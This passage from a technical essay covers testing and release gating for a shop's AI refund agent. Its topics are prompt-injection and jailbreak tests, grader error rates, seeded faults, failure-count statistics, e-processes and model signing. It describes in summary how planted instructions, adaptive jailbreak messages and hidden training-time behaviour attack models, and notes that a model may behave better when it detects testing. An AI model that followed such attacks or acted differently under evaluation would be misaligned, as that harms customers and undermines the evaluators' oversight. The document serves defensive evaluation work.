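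Soni used a test of this kind on the system with single-use tokens. Of the 500 test cases, 432 were attacks that tried to plant instructions in what the model read. A model with 7 billion parameters proposed actions, and the test counted only actions that the tools carried out. None of the attacks caused one. This is evidence about the token mechanism more than the model, which may have followed many of the planted instructions and proposed harmful actions that the tools didn't carry out. That could be good enough for the shop, since it cares about payments. But a system that blocked every action would also stop all 432 attacks, so this test too needs a matching test of usefulness.

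A copy of the shop also differs from the real one, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers.

### Models as graders

Politeness can't be checked from the records, so for requirements like this, developers increasingly use a model grader, a language model that receives a conversation and a written rule and outputs a verdict, usually with a reason. It is the only method described here that can apply a whole behaviour specification as written.

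OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report how well the models follow it, using 596 short conversations on 225 clauses. In one conversation, the developer of an app has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. A reply complies if it contains one haiku and nothing else. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7.

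GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because a trivial clause counts as much as a vital one. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause, all text-only and none written to trick the model. Some of the improvement was to be expected, since the document had changed after OpenAI trained the older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader, so its lead may partly come from applying the same interpretation of the rules in both roles.

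Ahmed and colleagues set a minimum standard that a company's model should follow the company's own rules, as judged by another of its models or the same one. Anthropic's models did so in 81.6 percent of tests, OpenAI's in 75.9 percent and Google's in 64 percent. Grading by all three companies' models gave similar results, which suggests that grader favouritism was not the main cause of the differences. The ranking still means little, because each company's models were tested against different rules. Google's Gemini models were tested against rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. All of the tested models are also several generations old.

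The wording of a rule also affected the verdicts. OpenAI's rule on refusals called for a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help, usually in one sentence, and Ahmed and colleagues found it easy to evaluate. Under a rule on preventing imminent harm, models were supposed to offer a disclaimer and generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, the graders marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues say the graders applied the rule literally and missed its intent, but they also blame its wording, which does discourage detailed instructions. A surprising verdict may therefore come from a fault in the model, the grader or the specification, and a person has to find out which.

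In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that developers should publish how closely their models follow their model specs and how they ensure it. The adherence figures would be more useful if developers also published the error rate of the grader that produced them.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) measured that error rate for a grader of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Its pipeline prepares the test cases, runs them, grades the replies and writes a report. It held 25 attack conversations with each of nine models, first using fixed messages and then using a second model to adapt the messages to the replies. A small, 3-billion-parameter grader decided whether each attack had succeeded, and the authors checked its verdicts by hand.

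| | Adapted messages | Fixed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 225 | 225 |
| Successful attacks, by human reading | 108 | 19 |
| Successful attacks, according to the grader | 113 | 60 |
| False alarms | 12 | 44 |
| Successful attacks that the grader missed | 7 | 3 |

With adapted messages, the grader was right in 206 of 225 cases (92 percent), and its failure count was nearly correct because its false alarms and missed failures almost cancelled out. With fixed messages, it reported a failure rate of 27 percent when the real rate was 8 percent, and 44 of the 60 failures it reported were false alarms.

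Much of this difference arises because the fixed messages produced far more harmless replies, and only harmless replies can cause false alarms. With adapted messages, the grader raised a false alarm on 12 of 117 harmless replies, about 10 percent. At that rate, the 206 harmless replies to fixed messages would have caused about 21 false alarms, more than the 16 attacks the grader correctly detected among replies to those messages. The actual rate for fixed messages was about twice as high, at 21 percent.

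According to the grader, Nemotron 3 Nano did worst of the nine models under fixed messages, with 13 failures in 25 conversations. The researchers confirmed only one of these and found one more that the grader had missed. A shop that chose its supplier by the grader's figures would have rejected this model for failures that mostly did not happen. Stronger systems have the same problem to some degree. In one jailbreak scenario, OpenAI found that Anthropic's models matched its own o3 model once it accounted for grader errors.

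A version that is nearly ready for release should fail rarely, so the right-hand column applies to the shop. A person should read every failure the grader reports before the shop acts on it, and a random sample of the passes to find failures the grader missed. An accuracy of 92 percent on one collection of conversations does not carry over to another with a different share of failures. The shop also has to allow for grader errors when it chooses the number of tests. Where a script can decide, as with the amount of a refund, a grader is unnecessary.

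### Planting faults to test the checks

The 800 illegal programs in the Ada suite tested whether a compiler would reject anything. A pipeline's own checks need a similar test, in which the tester deliberately inserts a defect, called a seeded fault. Besides removing the approval check from a copy of the refund tool, the shop might add rude replies to the grader's queue or submit an evidence record from last month's version. Guo and Wolfe similarly wrote compliant and non-compliant replies for each conversation, had people label them, and looked for disagreements between those labels and the grader's.

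Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, planted faults to test a whole release gate. Their system judges how repetitive a website is. A model that reads images and text rates each page and cites elements on the page as evidence. The gate releases the ratings only if every condition holds. For example, at least 95 percent of the outputs must have the right format, at least 90 percent of the citations must match something on the page, and pages with more repetition must always get higher ratings. Repeating a run must also give the same output, and the model must not give the same answer to nearly every page.

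An early experiment shows why the gate needs so many conditions. The prompt contained an example answer of zeros and hundreds, and the model copied this pattern in all 77 calls, whatever the page looked like. Repeated runs matched exactly, so a gate that tested only for repeatable output would have released ratings that had nothing to do with the websites.

To test the gate, Kong and Cao prepared 16 valid sets of outputs and 16 with seeded faults, including cut-off text, reversed ratings, citations of elements that don't exist and identical answers for every page. The full gate released all 16 valid sets and withheld all 16 faulty ones. A simpler gate that checked only the format released 12 of the 16 faulty sets, and one that checked format and repeatability released 10.

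The full gate could still miss outputs with no citations. Its citation check pooled the citations from all outputs and calculated the share that was valid. An output with no citations added nothing to the pool, so the share stayed at 100 percent. After an audit exposed this gap, the researchers built eight faulty sets in which some outputs had missing, malformed, too few or too many citations, and the gate released all eight. They then required each output to have two to four citations. With this rule, the gate withheld all eight faulty sets and still released eight valid ones.

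The shop's gate could have the same flaw. If it calculates the share of passes among the evidence records it finds, a candidate whose only record is a pass scores 100 percent. The gate can avoid this by working from the policy's list of required checks instead.

The perfect score on the first 16 faulty sets therefore covers only faults that somebody had listed. Kong and Cao say so, and they do not derive an error rate for real use from it. It helps if the seeded faults come from someone who did not write the check, since whoever wrote it is likely to overlook the same things twice. It also helps to add every fault that the checks miss in operation to the collection.

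A check can also be sound whether the model it examines is good or bad. The improved citation checker correctly judged all 504 test citations, half of which were invalid. When it was applied to 358 citations from a real model, none was valid. The gate withheld the ratings of both small models tested in this way.

### Checking every state of a small model

Seeded faults are only examples, so a check can catch all of them and still miss others. If the logic is simple enough, a program can go through every situation that can arise. For example, a refund above $100 can be described by three yes-or-no facts: whether an employee has approved it, whether a valid payment token exists, and whether the tool has paid. An employee can approve the refund at the start. The system issues a token only if there is an approval and no payment yet, and paying uses up the token. The three facts allow eight combinations,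 but a program that starts from "no, no, no" and follows every permitted step reaches only four. None of the four has a payment without an approval, so the rule holds in this model.

Suppose a programmer forgets the approval condition. The program then finds a violation in two steps, by issuing a token and then paying. If it explores all one-step sequences first, then all two-step sequences, and so on, the first violation it finds is the shortest, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

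Soni's check of the 291-state model works in the same way. Besides checking that no action gets through without a token, it checked that no action gets through after a supervisor has stopped the agent and that no token is used twice. Both of these additional rules held in every state. They have their own broken variants, in which the shortest violations the checker found took eight and five steps respectively. All the broken variants remain in the test suite as seeded faults for the checker, so the suite fails if a later change leaves the checker unable to find violations.

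A correct proof about the model is of little use if the program behaves differently. Soni's test suite checks for such differences by replaying traces (step-by-step records of what a system did) in the model. If the model does not permit a step in a trace, the suite fails, and someone has to correct the program or the model. Soni replayed one million legal traces, and the model accepted them all. It correctly rejected a trace that Soni wrote by hand to bypass the control component. In the running system, monitors also check a sample of events against the same rules.

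The million traces were synthetic, however. They show that the model accepts what Soni considers legal behaviour, but because they were based on the same understanding of the system as the model, they are unlikely to reveal where that understanding is wrong. Only the one handmade trace tested whether the model would reject illegal behaviour. Traces from real operation would be better evidence, although they cannot reveal errors in code that did not run during recording.

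The proof also covers only what the model contains. In the refund example, an employee could approve $120 and the agent could then change the amount to $1,200 before the tool pays. The program would still report no problems, because the model doesn't include amounts. Soni's model similarly leaves out the learned component that scores an action's risk. If that component rates a harmful action as safe, the control component issues a valid token and no rule is broken.

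Soni kept running the checks as the system grew over six more releases. The test suite expanded from 122 tests to 563, and the original rules held each time. Most of the new parts got their own small models, with between 8 and 273 states, and their own broken variants. This suggests that the method is practical to maintain, but one person wrote the system, the model, the rules, the faults and the tests. Soni has announced a public challenge for outside attackers and a trial of several months in real use, with acceptable error rates fixed beforehand. Neither was complete as of July 2026.

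## How many tests are enough to pass or block a release

The refund agent is allowed to disclose another customer's data in at most 1 percent of attack attempts. To check a candidate against this limit, the shop draws attacks at random from its fixed collection, runs them and counts the disclosures. An agent that exceeds the limit can still get through a run without any disclosures by chance, but the shop can make this unlikely by running enough attacks.

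### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the agent's true failure rate and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. For an agent at the limit, the shop wants this probability to be no more than α, usually 5 percent. So n has to satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent, a system must complete 299 attempts without a failure. A limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. By the rule of three, n attempts without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for translating written requirements into engineering models reached a conforming result in all 604 test cases. This supports a failure rate below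 about 0.5 percent, but only for cases like those tested.

The test's 95 percent confidence means that it blocks a candidate with a 1 percent failure rate about 95 percent of the time, not that a candidate that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good. Suppose that 95 of the shop's next 100 candidates are bad, with a failure rate of 1 percent, and the other five are good, with a rate of 0.1 percent. On average, the 299-attempt test passes 4.7 of the bad candidates and 3.7 of the good ones, so more than half of the released versions are bad.

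*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight published test suites. Seven of them have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, too few for a limit of 0.1 percent. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails on 0.1 percent of such requests would have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. Kaur concludes that a clean result is good evidence about common failures and weak evidence about rare ones, and that for very rare harms no practical number of prompts is enough. If the shop can tolerate only one wrong payment in a million, it has to rely on code that blocks such payments, since it can't run three million test conversations for every release.

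### What a strict test does to good candidates

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, passes the 299-attempt test with probability 0.995^299, or about 22 percent, so the gate blocks it nearly four times out of five. A test's power is the probability that it passes a candidate that meets the limit, and the zero-failure test has little power unless the candidate's failure rate is far below the limit.

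Allowing some failures helps, but it takes more attempts. If the shop allows k failures, n has to be large enough that an agent at the limit has k or fewer failures at most 5 percent of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts fail. The table gives the results for a limit of 1 percent.

| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
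|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | over 99% |

The shop can therefore run more attempts, or it can build an agent whose failure rate is so far below the limit that a small test is enough. Either way, it has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose it plans 299 attempts, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to reach the 473 in the second row. An agent at the limit can now pass with no failures in 299 attempts or with one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

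### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent attempts, which test writers rarely produce. The shop might write 30 attack stories and reword each of them ten times to get 300 attempts. If the agent resists one wording of a story, it will probably resist the others, so the rewordings add less information than new stories would. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per story and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 attempts then count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9 percent instead of 1 percent. If the agent reacts the same way to all ten wordings of each story, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5 percent.

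Repeated runs of one prompt raise a similar problem. In its model card for Claude 2, an old model, Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but Kaur points out that the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

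Attackers don't draw their messages at random. If one message in a thousand gets the agent to disclose an address, the agent easily meets the 1 percent limit, but an attacker who finds that message can resend it and succeed nearly every time. The shop can hire testers to search for such messages, but it can't put their results into the formula. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the previous reply has run one trial, and a second independent trial requires another tester to start again.

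Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what such a search can establish in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Their auditor looks for any sizeable group of cases on which a system performs below a required level. They tried it on a system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement in single categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Such a search can demonstrate a weak spot, sometimes with as few as 20 cases, but it can't estimate average performance because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. A pass means that this auditor found no weak spot. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak spot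 that exists. In the experiments, weak auditors often passed flawed systems.

The test cases may also differ from what the agent encounters in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Most of the real messages were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the collections resemble real attacks. But if an agent always fails on a kind of message that a collection leaves out, passing even a million tests from that collection will not reveal the failure.

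The count of failures also depends on the grader's accuracy. If a model grader catches 80 percent of disclosures, 299 attempts with no reported disclosure show that the rate of *detected* disclosures is at most 1 percent. The true rate can be as high as 0.01 / 0.8 = 1.25 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the shop has to run 373 attempts with no reported disclosure. This calculation assumes that the grader misses disclosures at random. If it never recognises a customer's address written in Polish, the test provides no evidence about how often the system discloses such addresses.

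The 80 percent is itself an estimate. The small jailbreak grader that Lempinen and colleagues checked by hand missed 3 of 19 successful attacks when the attack messages were fixed. The observed miss rate was therefore 16 percent, but with so few attacks the true rate could be as high as 36 percent. False alarms can also block a release that should pass. A grader that wrongly reports a disclosure in one of every 200 harmless replies would fail a perfect agent in 78 percent of 299-attempt tests, unless a person reviews the reported failures before they count.

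### No worse than the last version

Many release conditions compare the candidate with the version already in use. The shop might require that the share of valid refund claims a new agent grants be at most two percentage points lower than the old one's. Engineers often run both versions on the same cases and release the new one unless it does significantly worse. Like Paul and Nandy's fairness check, this rule is easier for a bad candidate to pass when the test is small. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any drop is smaller than the tolerance.

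Let D̂ be the measured change in the score, with a drop counted as negative, σ its standard error and ε the tolerance. At the 5 percent level the two rules are:

- No detected harm: release if D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε.
- Non-inferiority: release if D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

The no-detected-harm and non-inferiority rules differ only in a sign, which determines whether uncertainty favors releasing the new version or blocking it. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new version is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule releases this version 56 percent of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1 percent of the time.

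Zhang and colleagues simulated a release that has to pass in each of 32 groups of cases, such as different languages or kinds of customer, with 512 cases per group. In one group, the candidate was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and in all the others it was better than the old version. A no-detected-harm gate released it in 99.7 percent of trials, a gate that ignored statistical error in 41 percent, and a non-inferiority gate in 2.6 percent.

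The first figure is high because that gate used a common correction for running many checks. To avoid false alarms among 32 groups, the correction requires much stronger evidence of harm in each, and results from the one group with real harm almost never met that threshold. The non-inferiority gate doesn't need this correction because a bad candidate has to pass in every group, including the one where it is bad, and its chance of passing there is already at most 5 percent.

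This protection can also block good updates. Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on small networks that read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points and about 36 test cases per digit. The gate rejected every proposed update, including some with better average accuracy than the old network. The method subtracts a safety margin of √(2 ln(1/α)/n) from the measured change, and for 36 cases that margin is 41 points. A new version that scored the same as the old one would need about 6,660 cases per digit to pass. The margin is based on the worst-case variation in scores. More exact methods need fewer cases, but groups with only a few dozen cases will remain a problem.

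Testers can save effort by looking only at the cases where the two versions differ. If the old and new agents make the same decision on a claim, that claim can't affect the difference in their accuracy, whatever the right decision was. So if they disagree on 1 percent of claims, the new agent can be at most one point less accurate, and it meets a two-point tolerance without anyone working out the right answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a test on this fact. When the versions disagree too often to pass this way, people check a sample of the disagreements. In replayed data, 56 percent of harmless updates needed no human checking. The others needed a median of 327 checked cases, compared with 2,906 when people checked cases at random. The method suits decisions such as refund or no refund. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to rate, so the shop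 can't use it to test politeness.

An average can hide individual changes after an update, just as it did between file formats. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies negative flips, which are answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Small drops also add up. If each of ten releases loses two points, the tenth is 20 points worse than the original, even though each release was within the tolerance when compared with the one before it. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with one fixed older version.

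### Many checks and many attempts

A gate that runs many checks will block many good candidates. Suppose it runs 20 independent checks, each of which wrongly fails a good candidate 5 percent of the time. A good candidate then has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, made 81 comparisons over three updates and flagged 16 of them, including 11 serious enough to block a release. If each comparison had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about four flags would appear by chance.

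The shop could lower the false-alarm rate of each check to 0.25 percent, which brings the chance of any false alarm across 20 checks down to about 5 percent. But with the same number of test cases, every check would miss more real faults, which is how a harmful candidate got through in 99.7 percent of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Using more test cases reduces both kinds of error. It also helps to block releases only on the checks that matter and to have someone review the other results.

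An engineer who blames a failed check on chance and runs it again gives an unsafe agent another opportunity to pass. An agent at the 1 percent limit passes a single 299-attempt test about 5 percent of the time. If the shop repeats the test with new attacks until the agent passes, the chance of a pass within ten tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Testing many slightly different candidates has the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, 97.5 percent of trials led to a harmful release. Dividing the 5 percent allowance by the number of candidates reduced this to 3 percent. A shop that decides beforehand to allow ten tries can likewise set α to 0.5 percent for each, which raises the number of clean attempts required per try from 299 to 528.

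This correction isn't sufficient if every candidate faces the same attacks and the engineers see the results. They will repair the agent for exactly those attacks, and a later pass will mean little. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a way to reuse a test set under two conditions. The test cases must be independent of all the material that developers use, and developers may learn only whether a candidate passed, without scores or examples. Even these answers reveal a little about the test set, so the method sets aside part of the permitted error for every possible sequence of earlier answers. If one candidate is tested per round, the error allowed in round t after r earlier acceptances is

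α / [t(t + 1) · (r + 1)(r + 2) · C(t − 1, r)].

With α = 5 percent, the significance threshold is 1.25 percent in the first round but about one in 3.7 million in the tenth round after three acceptances. Later candidates therefore need a much larger improvement to pass.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies forest types, with a small language model proposing changes over 200 rounds. Under other acceptance rules, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their method accepted no false improvements, and its final program was nearly as good as the best alternative. But the experiment used only one dataset, with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 cases.

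### Evidence that a tester can check at any time

The zero-failure rule is awkward because it does not allow a tester to look at the results, see one failure and continue testing. An e-process removes this restriction. It is a running score for the evidence, and the tester may check it after every attempt. It is easiest to understand as a bet.

Suppose the shop starts with $1 and bets against the claim that its agent discloses data in 1 percent of attempts or more. After each clean attempt, it multiplies its money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After each disclosure, it multiplies its money by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is

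0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the shop loses money on average. In either case, no clever choice of when to stop can give it an expected profit. Formally, an e-process of this kind is a sequence of non-negative amounts E₀, E₁, E₂, … that starts at 1 and, if the claim is true, is never expected to grow at the next step.

Ville's inequality limits how often such a bet can succeed when the claim is true:

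P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

For α = 5 percent, the threshold 1/α is $20. The shop can check its money after every attempt and release the agent once it has $20, and an agent that violates the limit will pass at most 5 percent of the time. With such an agent the game is fair or worse, so the shop can't end with more on average than the $1 it started with. If it stopped at $20 more than one time in 20, its average would exceed $1.

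Without any disclosures, the shop reaches $20 after 332 attempts. A disclosure costs it nine tenths of its money, but it can continue. With one disclosure, it needs 586 clean attempts in all. The fixed tests needed 299 attempts with no disclosures and 473 with one. The shop needs more attempts because this method lets it check the results at any time.

The right bet also depends on the agent's true disclosure rate. This one works well if the rate is about 0.1 percent. At 0.5 percent, a disclosure comes about once in 200 attempts, but the shop needs about 254 clean attempts to win back what one disclosure costs. Its money therefore tends to shrink in the long run and may never reach $20, even though the agent meets the limit. A smaller bet would win less on each clean attempt but lose less on each disclosure. The shop may base each bet on earlier results, but it has to place the bet before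 it sees the next result.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the same idea to compare two versions of an agent. Cases where both are right or both are wrong don't count. When only the new version is right, the money increases by half, and when only the old one is right, it falls by half. Eight wins in a row turn $1 into $25.63, and the new version passes. With one loss, it needs ten wins. In tests on small language models that repeatedly changed their own instructions, accepting every change with a higher score let through many useless or harmful changes, whereas the bet let through almost none. The 5 percent limit applies to each proposed change separately, so a long series can still contain false acceptances. The test also requires evidence that the new version is better, which is stricter than requiring evidence that it is no worse.

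### From one output to a new version

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, use an e-process for a smaller decision, which is when a workflow should release a single output. In their case study, a language model writes a program, some visible tests score it, and the model tries again, up to ten times. Each new attempt gives a wrong program another chance to get a good score, so a rule that waits for one high score will sometimes release a wrong program. Cho and Sun want to limit such releases on infeasible tasks, meaning tasks for which the workflow can't produce a reliable solution:

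P(release | infeasible task) ≤ α.

Their method first collects wrong programs that scored well on the visible tests. It then compares each new score S_t with the n scores R₁, …, R_n in this collection:

p_t = (1 + number of R_i that are at least S_t) / (n + 1).

A small p_t means that few wrong programs have scored as well as the program being tested. The method turns p_t into a multiplier, which is larger when p_t is smaller, and releases the program when the product of the multipliers reaches 1/α. Of the 170 wrong programs in the collection, 24 had passed every visible test, so even a perfect score gives p_t = (24 + 1)/(170 + 1), or about 0.146. That score can't justify a release on its own when α is 10 percent.

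Cho and Sun tried the method on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each problem had 30 visible tests and 70 hidden ones, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. The table separates 30 problems that the model never solved in ten attempts from 148 that it solved at least once.

| Rule for releasing a program | Wrong releases on 30 unsolved problems | Share of 148 solved problems with a release | Share of those releases that were wrong |
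|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, α = 10% | 0 | 77% | 0% |
| E-process, α = 5% | 0 | 74% | 0.9% |
| One sufficiently small p_t, α = 20% | 2 | 99% | 2.7% |
| One sufficiently small p_t, α = 10% | 0 | 0% | – |
| Stable, high visible score | 7 | 93% | 2.9% |
| Model's own confidence | 23 | 78% | 12% |

The e-process made the fewest mistakes but released programs later, after about six attempts on average at α = 10 percent, compared with two or three for the rules based on confidence and stable scores. The safety result rests on only 30 problems, with no wrong releases. By the zero-failure rule, this supports an upper limit of 9.5 percent on the rate of wrong releases, which is just low enough to confirm the 10 percent target but not the 5 percent one.

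The guarantee also depends on the demanding assumption that, on an infeasible task, the next score is no more likely to be high than a score drawn from the collection of wrong programs, whatever has happened so far. This can fail when a model repeats a mistake. On one problem, the model kept producing wrong programs that passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each time, p_t was 0.216 and the evidence grew by a factor of about 1.185, reaching 5.5 after ten attempts. This was below the threshold of 10, so the method correctly released nothing. But four more attempts with the same score would have taken it past the threshold, because the method counted the same mistake as new evidence each time. Cho and Sun calculate how small departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee. If no multiplier exceeds M and the distribution of p_t is off by at most ε at each step, the limit after T steps rises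 from α to α(1 + Mε)^T. For M = 3, ε = 1 percent and ten steps, a limit of 10 percent rises to 13.4 percent.

To apply the method to system versions, the shop would treat each new version of the agent as one attempt. It would need earlier versions that it knows are bad but that still did well in the release tests. With only nine of them, p_t could never fall below 0.1. The shop would also have to assume that the next bad version won't do better in the tests than these did, which is doubtful when engineers learn from each failure or the supplier changes the model. The guarantee would limit releases only when the shop is unable to build a good agent at all, so evidence from six earlier versions could help to release a faulty seventh.

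It is safer to start a new e-process for each candidate and bet on single conversations, as in the $20 example. The shop then has to assume that the candidate stays the same throughout the test, that the attacks are independent draws from the stated collection, that every result is counted, and that the grader's errors are known. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate language models, likewise requires that the model be fixed before anyone draws the test cases. Successive candidates also have to share a total error limit of 5 percent. The shop could stay within it by allowing 2.5 percent for the first candidate and halving the allowance for each one after that. The first three candidates would then have thresholds of $40, $80 and $160, and would need 408, 485 and 561 clean attempts.

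## Tying test results to the exact version being released

The calculations for the refund agent apply only if the shop releases the version it tested, but someone may edit the prompt between the test and the release. Rerunning every test after every change would be expensive, and mostly unnecessary when someone has only corrected the documentation. The shop therefore needs a way to identify which version a result belongs to and a rule for deciding when an old result still counts.

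### Digests and signatures

A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever they do. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. Some different files must share a SHA-256 digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody has found a practical way to make two that do. If the digest in a test record matches that of the file on the server, it is therefore safe to treat the tested file and the one on the server as identical.

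A digest doesn't show who wrote a record. An engineer could change "fail" to "pass" in a test record and compute a new digest for the edited file. Digital signatures prevent this. The tester keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. A program computes a signature from the private key and the record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If a single character of the record changes, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a new one without the private key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

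An AI system consists of many files, and signing each one separately would make it easy to mix files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the digests of all the files, such as weights, settings and datasets, and puts one signature on the whole list. To verify a model, a program checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the list. The list can have its own digest, called a root hash, which changes whenever any listed file does. The refund agent's root hash could serve as an exact version number.

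*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between training and signing. It also recommends that users verify the signature just before loading the model. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A developer can also sign a claim about a model, such as a benchmark score. The signature ties the score to one set of files and one signer, but the Coalition notes that signing does not guarantee that a model performs well.

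### Recording how a version was made

A signed list of files doesn't show whether anyone carried out the required steps before release. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the Linux Mint operating system in which the attackers took over a web server and sent users to an altered copy of the system. Every package in the copy had a valid signature, but nothing verified the copy as a whole.

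In-toto connects the steps through a layout signed by the project's owner, which lists the steps, the people or machines allowed to carry out each one, and the files that must pass from one step to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the digests of its input and output files. For the refund agent, the layout might require fine-tuning, testing and packaging, in that order. The weights must have the same digest when they leave fine-tuning, enter testing and enter packaging. If someone swaps the weights after the test, the digests no longer match and verification fails. It also fails if a step is missing or the wrong person signed its record.

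Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a signed claim applies to whatever file has the stated digest, regardless of the file's name. A test record for one version of "refund-agent-final" therefore doesn't apply to a later version with the same name. The in-toto project also has a standard format for test results, with fields for the configuration and the tests that passed and failed.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for grading how far users can trust the record of how software was built. Its Build track has three levels above zero. At level 1, a record exists, but anyone can easily forge it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents the build's own code from accessing the signing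 key, which protects against tampering during the build.

Even level 3 of SLSA does not guarantee a complete list of the files that a build used, because the list is only "best effort" in SLSA's format. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the list should include both, but a build can reach level 3 without listing them.

Engineers can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and get an identical file, which shows that nobody tampered with the build. Training an AI model twice, however, gives different weights, even with the same data and machines. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a digest therefore identifies a model but gives no evidence of how it was produced. Attackers who control the training machines can add a hidden behaviour and still obtain valid signatures for the result.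 The paper suggests verifying the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and file conversion, in the usual way, so that only the training itself would depend on trust in the organisation that signed the record.

### When an old result is still valid

In-toto and SLSA help to establish what a file is and where it came from. A release gate also has to decide whether last month's test result applies to today's candidate. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla give an exact rule for this. In their model, a policy lists the required checks for each level of risk. Each check has a contract, which states the files and settings it depends on (its declared inputs), the maximum age of its results, and the testers allowed to sign them. An evidence record is valid for a candidate if it meets six conditions:

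- Signer: a tester authorised for this check signed the record.
- Contract: the record carries the digest of the check's current contract.
- Context: the record and the candidate have the same intended use, deployment setting and risk level.
- Inputs: the record lists exactly the declared inputs, and each digest matches the candidate.
- Age: the record has not expired.
- Result: the check passed.

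Suppose the declared inputs to the test for disclosures of customer data are the weights, the main prompt, the tools, the settings, the collection of attacks and the grader, and its results expire after 30 days. If an engineer edits the refund tool, the tool's digest changes, which invalidates the old record. If someone edits the staff handbook, the record stays valid, so the shop can reuse it. A new grader also invalidates the record, as it should, because it might reach a different verdict on the same replies.

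A candidate is admissible if it names the policy now in force and has a valid record for every required check. In symbols, a candidate *a* with risk level *r* is admissible under policy *P* if

π(a) = π(P), and every check k in M(r) has a record that is valid for a.

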